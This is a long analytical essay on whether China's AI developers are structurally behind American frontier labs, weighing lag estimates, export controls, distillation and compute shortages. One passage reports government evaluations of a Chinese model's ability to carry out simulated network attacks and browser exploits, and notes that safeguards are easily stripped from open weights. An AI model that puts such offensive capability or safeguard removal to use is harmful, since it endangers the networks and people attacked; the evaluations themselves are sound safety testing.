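# Whether China's AI sector is structurally behind the Western frontier

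## The dispute and the background it needs

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI) models, and so far the American companies have stayed ahead. The research institute Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier (the most capable models at a given date) since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models reached roughly the same capabilities seven months later on average. Some observers think this lag is structural, meaning that it comes from lasting features of China's economy and institutions and would remain even if one restriction, such as the American limits on chip sales, were lifted. Others think that Chinese developers have already caught up, that only a shortage of chips holds them back, or that the frontier is the wrong thing to measure.

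Estimates of the lag were similar in 2024 and 2026. In September 2024 Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who founded the Chinese startup 01.AI, put the top Chinese language models six to nine months behind, according to NBC New York's *China's AI models lag their U.S. counterparts by 6 to 9 months*. Six months later he cut the figure to three months in some areas, as reported in Free Malaysia Today's *DeepSeek narrows China-US AI gap to 3 months, says 01.AI founder* (2025). His estimate for November 2026 was back up to six to 12 months, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’*. Lee invests in Chinese AI and his figures are judgements rather than measurements, but others give similar estimates. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said six to eight months in a summer 2026 interview with Froman (2026), in *The Latest in U.S.-China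 AI Competition*.

People who accept nearly the same estimate of the gap draw opposite conclusions from it. Lee considers it an achievement for companies that have fewer resources and care more about profit than about winning a race. McGuire thinks Chinese developers are "exploiting every avenue available" to keep their position and are becoming more dependent on American technology as they do so. Others reject that estimate. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (July 2026) declared the American lead gone, and Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, puts the gap at two to three months in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

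People can disagree in this way about a constant lag because a follower that stays seven months behind is advancing as fast as the leader. Observers can describe that as failing to catch up or as keeping up, but neither description explains what causes the lag.

### The developers

The three American companies that matter most here are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, which makes Gemini. All three keep the weights of their best models private. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training that determine its behaviour. Customers pay to use the models on machines the companies own or rent, and never receive a copy.

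The Chinese side consists of three startups and two internet giants. The startups are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai (also called Zhipu), which makes the GLM models. The giants are Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, which makes Doubao. The startups usually publish the weights of their main models, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify them. Alibaba publishes many Qwen models but has often held back the largest, and ByteDance mostly keeps Doubao closed. Chinese models therefore tend to be open-weight and Western ones closed, though OpenAI and Google have also published the weights of some smaller models.

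Lee attributes the Chinese preference for open weights to competition between venture-funded firms, not to an organised government effort. But Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that investors with government ties took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist quoted in DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), adds the practical motive that outside programmers help to test and improve a model they can download.

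### How a model is made

Every stage of the work uses compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply.

The first stage is pre-training. A developer starts with a network of randomly set parameters and feeds it trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model predicts each next token, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Larger models tend to retain more of their training text. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives this as the reason its Pro model does much better on knowledge tests than the smaller Flash version. Pre-training a leading model uses thousands of chips for weeks or months.

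Post-training turns this text predictor into something useful. Developers show the model examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem or a programming job, a checker scores the attempt, and the procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This stage uses compute both to generate the many attempts required and to learn from them. Long tasks make it harder. Z.ai's report *GLM-5* (2026) describes reinforcement learning methods for agents, which are models that plan and carry out many steps with little guidance. These methods let the model learn continuously from long interactions.

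Once the model is finished, the developer runs it for users, and each token it reads or writes requires more compute. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, and training takes about three times as many. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for each token, so it needs roughly 74 billion operations per token, while a model of the same size that used all its parameters would need about 1.3 trillion. Developers can also use more compute at this stage to get better answers, by letting the model reason longer before it replies.

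Serving customers, training models and doing research compete for the same chips. Research needs them because a laboratory runs many small experiments before it commits to a large training run. Lee counts research among the good reasons American companies have for spending more, because the best researchers want enough computing power to try things out.

### Benchmarks, distillation and export controls

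A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with answers that an evaluator can check, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. The choice of benchmark can greatly affect how far behind a model appears. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model must rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78%. DeepSeek's own selection of tests put V4 level with American models about two months old, whereas CAISI's put it level with one about eight months old. CAISI committed to its tests in advance instead of picking them by their results, which counts in its favour.

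Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model. *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's abilities this way, and that Beijing calls such claims "groundless". Even McGuire, who wants Washington to act against the practice, says it replaces only part of the training process.

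Since October 2022, American export controls have restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. A developer short of chips can shrink the pre-training run, collect fewer attempts in reinforcement learning, skip experiments or serve fewer users. It can also use domestic chips. Z.ai says it adapted GLM-5 to seven Chinese chip platforms, including Huawei's, but the work it describes concerns the software for running a model and does not prove that Z.ai trained the model on those chips.

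### The releases that moved the debate

Four Chinese releases come up again and again in arguments about the lag.

- January 2025: DeepSeek R1. DeepSeek published this reasoning model on 20 January under a licence that allowed free copying and reuse. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) links its low cost to its design, to heavy use of reinforcement learning and to engineering under export controls. Stock markets around the world fell.
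- April 2026: DeepSeek V4. According to DeepSeek, the strongest version matched the best closed models on many reasoning tests and beat all earlier open-weight models by 20 percentage points on a test of factual recall. CAISI's eight-month estimate followed on 1 May.
- June 2026: Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model*, describes it as the first Chinese model to reach the global top three on a major benchmark.
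- July 2026: Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot released it on 16 July and posted its weights on 27 July. At 2.8 trillion parameters it was one of the largest open-weight models ever. Developers in blind comparisons preferred it to every leading American model for front-end coding, the part of a website that users see, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

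K3 shows how quickly a ranking goes out of date. The testing firm Artificial Analysis placed it third in the world in July. By mid-September it was ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). K3 also wasn't as cheap as R1 had been. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and McGuire points out that some versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's flagship models cost less.

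Chinese developers have continued to release models at a steady pace since. Moonshot released an upgraded Kimi in October and deliberately limited its ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). Xinhua's review of November's AI news, *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), lists Alibaba's Qwen4-Max and Z.ai's GLM-5.4 among the month's releases. The leading American models in December 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 series.

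### Two senses of "underperforming"

Saying that China's AI sector underperforms can mean either that it is behind the leader or that it achieves less than expected given its chips, money and talent. Much of the argument confuses the two, but a sector can easily be behind while achieving as much as its resources would suggest.

Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory with a third of the leader's compute could be expected to trail by 12 months. If it trails by seven, it is behind but doing better than expected. Now suppose that another laboratory has the same chips, money and staff as the leader but trails by three months. It is closer to the frontier but underperforming, because a lack of resources doesn't explain the gap.

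Lee describes frugal companies a few months behind much richer ones, which is lagging without underachieving. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, comes closer to alleging underachievement. Yu told China Daily that the country has built a lot of computing capacity but hasn't turned all of it into as seamless a system as American developers have, partly because Chinese chips run on different software systems and developers lose time adapting models to each. Judged by its number of chips, China therefore seems to get too little out of them, although its results may be what one would expect from the computing power that developers can actually use. Distillation also complicates the comparison, because access to a stronger model's outputs is itself a resource, and a follower that has it ought to be closer to the leader than its chips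 alone would suggest.

If a shortage of compute explains the whole lag, and export controls explain the whole shortage, then lifting the controls should eventually close the gap, and structural explanations such as weak demand or cautious institutions are unnecessary. If a lag remains after allowing for compute, it has some other cause. But the shortage may itself have structural causes. A country whose AI companies earn little, or whose factories cannot make advanced chips, could be short of compute even without American restrictions.

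### Why governments care about a few months

DW reports that Washington treats the lead as critical because it expects whoever controls the most advanced AI to gain a military, economic and technological advantage. Cyberattacks are the most concrete example. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models did so in six and seven of ten. On a separate set of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, K3 never gained the ability to run code of its own choosing, while the top models did so on 20 flaws on average. The simulated network had no active defenders, so these figures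 overstate what any of the models could do to a well-guarded company. The gap between K3 and the top models is still large, given that people measure the lag in months.

The lag also matters for security, because anyone who holds a model's weights can strip out its safeguards fairly easily. K3's safeguards did not stop the testers from attempting attacks in any case. When a closed American model acquires a dangerous ability, defenders have roughly the length of the lag before anyone can download an open-weight model with the same ability. Epoch AI put the general lag of open-weight models behind closed ones at four months on average in the first part of 2026. Beijing is worried about abilities that American models already have. In September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Claude and GPT as examples of AI that could help attackers find and exploit software flaws.

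The lead also affects how strictly Washington can regulate its own companies. While China is close behind, McGuire argues, American politicians will hesitate to impose safety rules for fear of losing the lead, and Chinese developers will cut corners because catching up looks possible. A longer lead would give the United States time to write careful rules. McGuire would lengthen it by cutting Chinese developers off from American chips, which would work only if their progress depends on those chips.

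## The case that the lag is structural

McGuire's plan assumes that Chinese progress depends on American chips. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who has followed AI closely for years, argued in *The State of Chinese AI* (2024) that chips matter less than the plan assumes and that China would trail even if it could buy them freely. The essay began as a reply to the economist Scott Sumner, who had seen Gwern's post about low prices for some advanced chips in Chinese wholesale markets and asked whether the prices mostly reflected low demand or widespread evasion of the export controls. Gwern thought both contributed, but mostly low demand, and used that answer to build what he called an "extreme bear case" (the most pessimistic reading).

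The argument has six steps.

1. China has many advanced chips, but no single owner has enough of them in one place. Gwern guessed that the mainland held hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's H100s, a dozen here and a thousand there. Training a frontier model takes one owner with a large, tightly connected cluster and three months or more to run it. Smugglers with a few chips in their luggage can't supply that, whereas Elon Musk could assemble over 100,000 chips in the United States within about a year.
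2. Small lots of chips are good enough for training small models and for serving users. Many companies can do both, often with models that anyone can download for free, so AI becomes a commodity and profits fall to almost nothing.
3. Developers therefore tune existing models and copy proven Western results. Gwern's examples were GPT-4's coding skills, OpenAI's video generator Sora and the image generator Midjourney. Copying is safer because somebody else has already shown that the idea works.
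4. Customers and investors won't pay. The economy is gloomy, and cheap models that do only some things well excite nobody. Even free ones would have few uses that could quickly transform an economy.
5. Founders and officials have reasons to avoid risk. A founder whose startup fails may have to repay investors out of personal savings, and few want to end up like Jack Ma, the Alibaba founder who fell out with the authorities. Nobody in government wants to suggest that Xi Jinping has misjudged AI.
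6. China therefore reaches each milestone after the leader has moved on, and would mostly keep doing so if the controls ended.

Gwern offered all this "for the sake of argument", didn't hold it very strongly, and admitted knowing no Mandarin. The evidence came from public reporting by outlets such as the *Financial Times* and Sixth Tone, an English-language magazine based in Shanghai. The passages on demand and risk, which matter most, contain no figures and consist largely of rhetorical questions. *The State of Chinese AI* was still on Gwern's website in June 2026 with no update or retraction.

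### Which premises carry the conclusion

People who blame chips alone can accept the first half of Gwern's argument. They disagree with the claim that lifting the export controls would change little, which the first half does not support. Gwern himself says the controls work mainly by preventing anyone in China from building a large cluster. If Nvidia could sell freely, a Chinese company could put 100,000 chips in one building and would face less pressure to build small, unprofitable models.

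The remaining explanations are weak demand and the penalties for risk. They have to explain why nobody in China would place the order, or why a buyer would use the chips only to repeat what an American company had done the year before. Some copying would also continue, since Gwern attributes it to both caution and a lack of chips.

A developer whose rich owner wants to do research can operate without strong demand or outside investors, at least until a training run costs more than the owner can afford. According to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, the hedge fund High-Flyer paid for all of DeepSeek's work, and DeepSeek had no plans to raise money elsewhere.

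The low chip prices that prompted the exchange are weaker evidence of low demand than they seem. Companies desperate for chips would usually bid up the price, so low prices suggest either few buyers or plenty of smuggled supply. But controls that stop anyone from combining chips could make clusters of 100,000 H100s extremely scarce while individual chips sell cheaply. If Gwern is right that the chips are scattered, prices could be low even though Chinese developers badly wanted to train frontier models.

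### A steady lag or a widening one

Gwern describes China as "somehow" always being "just 6 months behind", and the quotation marks around both phrases are Gwern's own. Gwern didn't measure the lag and uses the figure to mock people who kept repeating it, so a lag of four or ten months would not contradict the essay.

Gwern suggests that the obstacles may grow with each increase in scale. Gwern thinks one or two keen research groups could match a model trained on 128 chips, but doubts that Baidu, Alibaba or Tencent would have the will to match one trained around 2028 on a million chips, using the output of several nuclear power plants.

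A steady lag and a widening lag are different predictions. If each generation is harder to match than the last, the follower takes longer every time and the lag widens. It stays steady only if something offsets the growing difficulty, and Gwern doesn't say what that would be. Both predictions could be right at different times. The lag might hold steady while training runs remain affordable, then widen once they require a backer willing to take a large risk. If so, a steady lag up to 2026 is weak evidence about whether it will widen later.

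### Falling behind by choice

Gwern gave a somewhat different account in the same month, in a thread replying to *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, an article by the journalist Garrison Lovely in Obsolete. The article criticised a congressional commission for proposing a crash programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across all cognitive work. Larks (2024) reposted almost all of Gwern's thread in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*.

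According to the thread, China trails largely because its leaders don't think the AI race is worth running. They care more about chips, Taiwan and demographics, and nobody will spend a billion dollars on a single training run without explicit approval from the top leadership. China can let the Americans find out what works and then produce it more cheaply, as the carmaker BYD did after Tesla.

Gwern attributed much of this to the physicist Steve Hsu, who had recently visited China, but Hsu disagreed with the summary. Larks' commenters reported Hsu as saying that Chinese government and industry were planning together to stay at the AI frontier, and that Chinese scientists do pursue big breakthroughs when the gains are obvious. Hsu had described a "quiet confidence" in China, which Gwern took for apathy. The transcript of Hsu's podcast supports Hsu, because it describes the people he met as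 confident that China would get its AI training done and would not fall far behind. The thread's main source therefore rejects its main inference, which seriously weakens it as evidence.

Gwern's essay *'Winning' AI Arms Races* repeats the thread's argument and calls the causes of the lag deep and hard to fix. But it also gives the United States a lead of one year, or two at most, in reaching AGI, after which Xi would declare a national emergency and China would race to build its own. In that scenario, a single decision in Beijing overcomes the causes of the lag. Both claims could be true if what China lacks is will and an American success would supply it. But then the lag depends on what China's leaders believe about AI, which can change much faster than the country's consumer spending or its treatment of failed founders.

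### Later versions of the argument

Like Gwern, Guo and Xu (2026) emphasize demand and institutions. In *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, the two scholars at Stanford's center on the Chinese economy argue that Communist Party control of courts, banks and markets holds down household income and steers capital into state projects. They say the party can produce an isolated success, as the Soviet Union did with Sputnik, but a long run of innovations needs customers who can pay and investors who are free to take risks.

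They differ from Gwern on compute, which they call arguably the most fundamental ingredient of AI. They blame China's shortage on both the export controls and a lack of funding, and they argue that the shortage reinforces itself, because a company short of chips serves fewer users, so it earns less and collects less of the data that would improve its models. They conclude that China "could fall permanently behind", which is a stronger prediction than a steady lag.

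Their comparison with Sputnik fits DeepSeek poorly, because a private hedge fund paid for DeepSeek. Their historical rule, that industrial revolutions have emerged only under advanced democratic capitalism, rests on very few cases. Britain in the late 1700s is a doubtful example because only a small minority could vote. The rule also concerns which country transforms its economy first, and China could lose that contest and still have models only a few months behind the best.

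Gradient Flow's 2026 newsletter *China's AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* sets politics aside and calls the gap "structural rather than cyclical" because several problems make one another worse. Chip shortages slow experiments, heavy reliance on distillation limits how good a model can get, and chasing benchmark scores diverts engineers from making models useful. Large consumer platforms also press their AI teams to ship products. Meanwhile, American companies learn from the failures that demanding users around the world report.

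Compounding explains how a gap could persist, but the causes of the gap could still change. The chip shortage results partly from American policy, and a determined manager could stop chasing benchmarks. The newsletter also makes a narrower claim than Gwern does. It finds a large American advantage in coding agents that doesn't appear to be closing, but says the overall lead has changed hands more than once since early 2025. That conflicts with Epoch AI's finding that every frontier model since 2023 was American.

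Some of the strongest support comes from inside Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* translates a January 2026 panel in Beijing. Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher formerly at OpenAI, named two "major structural constraints": the difficulty of making advanced chips, and a business market less willing to pay than America's. He thought a shortage of people willing to make very risky bets mattered more than either. Gwern gave a similar list, but without being able to read the Chinese evidence, as Yao can.

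Yao nevertheless rated the chance of a Chinese company leading the world within three to five years as "quite high", and thought that much of the difference in research culture might simply reflect China's later start. Lin Junyang, who led technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance at 20% and called even that very optimistic. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, warned that the gap might be widening, because China's successes with open-weight models obscure how good the closed American ones are. But Lin and Tang saw younger researchers becoming bolder. All three accept much of Gwern's diagnosis but do not treat the problem as permanent.

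### What a constant lag can show

A constant lag doesn't by itself imply a structural cause. Lasting export controls could produce a constant lag, as could copying each advance after a fixed delay or having different priorities. In written testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan put China's top models several months or more behind, but said the country's policymakers want AI in factories, hospitals and public services and are not aiming for AGI.

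The record since 2023 can't show what would happen without the controls, because they were in force throughout, but the years before them offer some evidence. *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019) described it as already conventional wisdom in July 2019 that China was close to leading the world in AI, though the Oxford researcher Jeffrey Ding considered its abilities exaggerated. Gwern asked why people were still making the same prediction in 2024. More than three years of that period came before the controls of October 2022, which supports the view that chips were never the whole problem. It doesn't show a lasting handicap, though, because Chinese companies may just have started late on large language models.

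Gwern ends the essay by asking where the European, Japanese and South Korean work on deep learning is. These places faced no comparable chip embargo, yet none has produced a frontier model since 2023 either. That strengthens the case that access to chips is not enough. It also weakens the case that Chinese institutions in particular are to blame for the lag, because democracies with independent courts have fallen short too. The question may be why the United States is ahead, and the answer may have little to do with anything peculiar to China.

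It is also unclear how long the Chinese features will last. Carnegie Endowment (2025) divides Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four eras. A crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to 2022, to which Gwern's mention of Jack Ma seems to refer, gave way to looser rules meant to revive growth. Company habits can change too. *fast-following the Moonshot* (2025), an essay on the discussion site The Motte, credits DeepSeek with changing how its rivals work. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said that Chinese innovation lacked confidence rather than capital, and that attitudes would shift once a few bold innovators succeeded. After R1, Moonshot stopped buying advertising and put its resources into a stronger base model. If one success can change a rival's strategy within months, at least some of the caution Gwern described was not structural.

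### Whether any outcome could refute the thesis

After R1 appeared, *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a post on LessWrong, accused the forum's members of underestimating China and refusing to admit it. Lovely replied that DeepSeek's models were impressive but "didn't advance the absolute capabilities frontier", so they had not clearly falsified Gwern's thread. When the critic asked what would falsify it, Lovely suggested a sign that a government was racing towards AGI, such as moving a large share of the country's compute into a state-run project. That would test whether China is racing, but not whether the lag is structural.

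The critic had found a real weakness, because the essay can accommodate any trend in the lag. A steady lag confirms its main prediction, and a widening one confirms its remark about growing obstacles. If the lag seems to shrink, a defender can dispute the evidence by counting unreleased models, as an exchange in spring 2026 showed. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, another forum post, put the gap at under two months, because Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored 54 on Artificial Analysis' index against 53 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. One reply pointed out that Anthropic was already using a stronger model, Mythos, internally in February, which brought the estimate back to about six months.

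That reply was reasonable, since Mythos existed and the frontier includes unreleased models. But it is inconsistent to count only released models while China trails and then add secret ones as soon as it catches up. Outsiders rarely know what a company has in its laboratory, so a defender of the thesis could always suppose that it has something better. Defenders can dismiss benchmark results too. Willison (2026) notes that Moonshot's own tests put its newer Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly level with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but a sceptic can always answer that Moonshot chose the tests. Testing the thesis therefore requires deciding in advance which models and benchmarks count.

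Gwern posed three questions about who would lead in research, data centres and models over the following 18 months, and a clear Chinese lead would have counted against the essay. But an American lead would not show that Chinese demand or institutions were the cause, since the United States could be ahead for other reasons. Testing that explanation requires seeing whether a Chinese developer with as much compute as its American rivals would still trail them.

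## Three opposing views: caught up, short only of chips, or running a different race

No Chinese developer has had as much compute as its American rivals, so nobody can yet compare them on equal compute. People who reject the structural explanation argue from what Chinese developers have achieved with less. Some say these developers have caught up, which would leave almost no lag to explain. Others accept the lag but blame it on chips alone, or say China has focused on uses of AI for which the frontier matters less.

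### The case that China has caught up

Two days after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". According to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026), Fedasiuk thought that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" that the best Chinese models were six to eight months behind, and that the gap was now "something approaching a matter of weeks".

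K3's rank supports this. Artificial Analysis scored it above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and below only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest models from the same two companies. Axios noted that the models K3 had caught up with defined the American frontier "just weeks ago". So until Fable 5 and Sol came out, no American model on the market scored higher than K3. A lag is the time since the leader first had the follower's present capability, so "weeks" is a fair answer for anyone who counts only released models and trusts this index.

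K3 was also cheaper to run than Fable 5 and Sol, though only by about a tenth in Sol's case. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Artificial Analysis found that K3 cost an average of $0.95 per task, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5 and $1.06 for Sol. The cost matters because a company that had to spend far more per answer to match its rivals would not really have caught up.

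The speed of the gains also impressed people. According to Fortune (2026), analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at roughly two to three months, down from earlier estimates of 12 to 14. But China's apparent rate of progress depends heavily on which earlier estimate is used. Kai-Fu Lee's estimate for September 2024 was already six to nine months, and the gap has narrowed much less from that starting point.

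Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly collection of AI statistics, had reached a similar verdict before K3 appeared. According to State of AI, which publishes its own annual report, the index's 2026 edition found that the gap had "effectively closed". *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported the finding in April, the same month CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and judged it about eight months behind. The two results are compatible because Stanford compared scores rather than months, and a small difference in scores can take a long time to make up. State of AI still treats a Chinese lead at the public frontier as a prediction, to be tested by whether apparent wins hold up across coding, reasoning and tests that mix text with images.

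The case would be much weaker if K3 merely reproduced the answers of American models. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, called K3 "a very good model" and said that distillation could not explain its performance, Flanders-China reports. This is a notable concession because OpenAI has long attributed Chinese progress to distillation. The Brookings podcast *The Beijing Brief* (2026) drew the same conclusion from how close K3 came to the top models. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) gives two examples of original work: the change in reinforcement learning that made DeepSeek's R1 efficient, and Moonshot's methods for getting swarms of agents to cooperate.

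### From one model's rank to the frontier

The parity argument is weakest where it treats K3's position on one index as a measure of the whole frontier. Moonshot released K3 with results on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on only 12. So on tests that Moonshot chose to publish, K3 was about level with OpenAI's best public model, Sol, and clearly behind Anthropic's, Fable 5.

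Other writers who rated K3 highly still put it months behind. Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, called it "a true frontier model" and estimated that the gap had shrunk from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed six months and ruled out anything under four. Mowshowitz noted that Moonshot had run every benchmark at maximum effort, with K3 typically using many more tokens than Fable or Sol did in similar tests. Mowshowitz suspected that K3 did better on benchmarks than in practical work, and thought the remaining months were "denser" than before. If American models improve faster than they used to, a six-month lag in 2026 can mean a larger difference in ability than an eight-month lag did earlier.

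Rankings of released models also leave out some of the strongest ones. Anthropic built Fable 5 on Mythos 5, which it offers only to a few organisations. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* described K3 as "still pre-Mythos", meaning that it couldn't easily break into software that defenders had not yet strengthened with Mythos' help. Anthropic gave selected partners an early version of Mythos in April 2026 and was reportedly using it internally in February. That would put K3 at least three to five months behind in hacking, depending on which date is used. Chris McGuire told Froman that K3 was probably the most capable Chinese model, but that the joint test by the American and British governments didn't support Moonshot's claim that it was comparable to Fable.

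The timing also made K3 look better. A follower looks closest to the leader in the week it releases a new model. Fedasiuk wrote before Moonshot had posted the weights and before newer American models pushed K3 down the rankings.

Fedasiuk's later claims are more modest than the title of the July report. In the August essay, Fedasiuk accuses Chinese companies of using fraud to take frontier work that American companies pay for. A company that relies on this can be only weeks behind, but it can't take the lead because it needs someone ahead of it. In October, *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026) predicted that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable. Companies that are behind often give their weights away to win users. If they retreat from this practice, it may be because they now expect to sell their models on quality, but it may equally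 be because they need the money.

Heritage Foundation's *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* says China has "nearly caught up" and argues that the United States should therefore drop its "fashionable AI fears" and regulate lightly. Others, discussed next, draw the opposite lesson from a small gap.

### The case that only chips are missing

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) states this view most fully. It grants that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent, plentiful cheap energy and a lot of data, but argues that they lack compute and that their other strengths matter little without it.

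More chips let a company train larger models and run more experiments. Researchers use those experiments to find better algorithms, which get more out of every chip. Anthropic therefore considers clever algorithms a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it. It expects the leader's advantage to compound faster as models do more of the research.

Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans which found that Huawei would produce 4% as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions.

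Anthropic argues that Chinese models are only several months behind despite this shortage because Chinese developers have found ways around it. Some use smuggled chips. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Others rent chips abroad. The *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. The export controls don't prevent this because they cover the sale of chips, not remote access to them. The House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it by May. Anthropic also accuses Chinese laboratories of distilling American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and of using the same models to speed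 up their own research.

The paper's two scenarios for 2028 depend on whether Washington and its allies shut down these workarounds. If they do, American models could be 12 to 24 months ahead, with the lead still growing. If they don't, or if they relax the controls, Chinese models will be a few months behind at most. Anthropic adds that with unrestricted access to American chips, China would have had everything it needed to match or surpass American AI, while Gwern's essay predicts the opposite.

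### Doing more with less

On this view, Chinese developers achieve more than one would expect from their resources. *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (Chan, 2026) reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, about nine times as much per company per year.

The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in July that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Days later Moonshot, which has roughly 300 employees, released K3, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Early assessments put K3 level with Opus 4.8 and short of Fable 5, so SemiAnalysis was right that a shortage of chips would keep Chinese models from the very top. But its statement gave little indication of how close one could come.

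A shortage of chips may do more harm after a company has trained its model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) notes that even American companies have used only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. A country with less total compute can concentrate enough of it to train a competitive model, but will then struggle to run that model for many users or to test a wide range of research ideas. Lennart Heim, who then led RAND's work on compute, made the same argument in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (2025). He expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, but thought the American advantage in total chips would matter more.

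Three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. CEPA, another Washington think tank, combines the two views, arguing that models are approaching parity, so compute will decide who comes out ahead.

At the January 2026 panel in Beijing, Yao Shunyu of Tencent counted chipmaking among China's structural constraints but considered the reluctance to take large risks more important. His view contradicts the claim that China lacks only compute.

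### Whether chips are really the only shortage

Anthropic's own paper undermines the claim that China is short only of chips. It acknowledges that Chinese laboratories lack compute and also "the revenues and capital" to pay for enough of it. Lifting the export controls would let them order chips but would not give them the money. The paper also says that Beijing spent enormous sums on its chip industry for years before the controls began, and that Chinese chipmakers still can't make enough advanced chips. Both problems would outlast the controls, so this view overlaps with the structural one more than it first appears. Europe's absence from the frontier also counts against the view that chips are the only constraint.

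Anthropic believes that the difference in compute is widening, yet estimates of the lag were about the same in 2026 as in 2024, and several people thought K3 had shortened it. If compute alone determined the lag, it should have grown. Anthropic can answer that smuggling, offshore data centres and distillation have made up the difference. That may be right, but nobody outside the companies knows how much those routes supply, and the paper doesn't show the basis for its estimate of a 12-to-24-month lead without them.

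Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion. It competes with Chinese companies that sell cheaper models or give them away. It asks Washington to tighten controls on their access to chips, punish distillation of American models and promote American AI abroad, and each would help Anthropic's business. Much of the evidence on distillation comes from American labs' own investigations, and Fedasiuk wants CAISI or another independent body to be able to verify it before Washington imposes sanctions.

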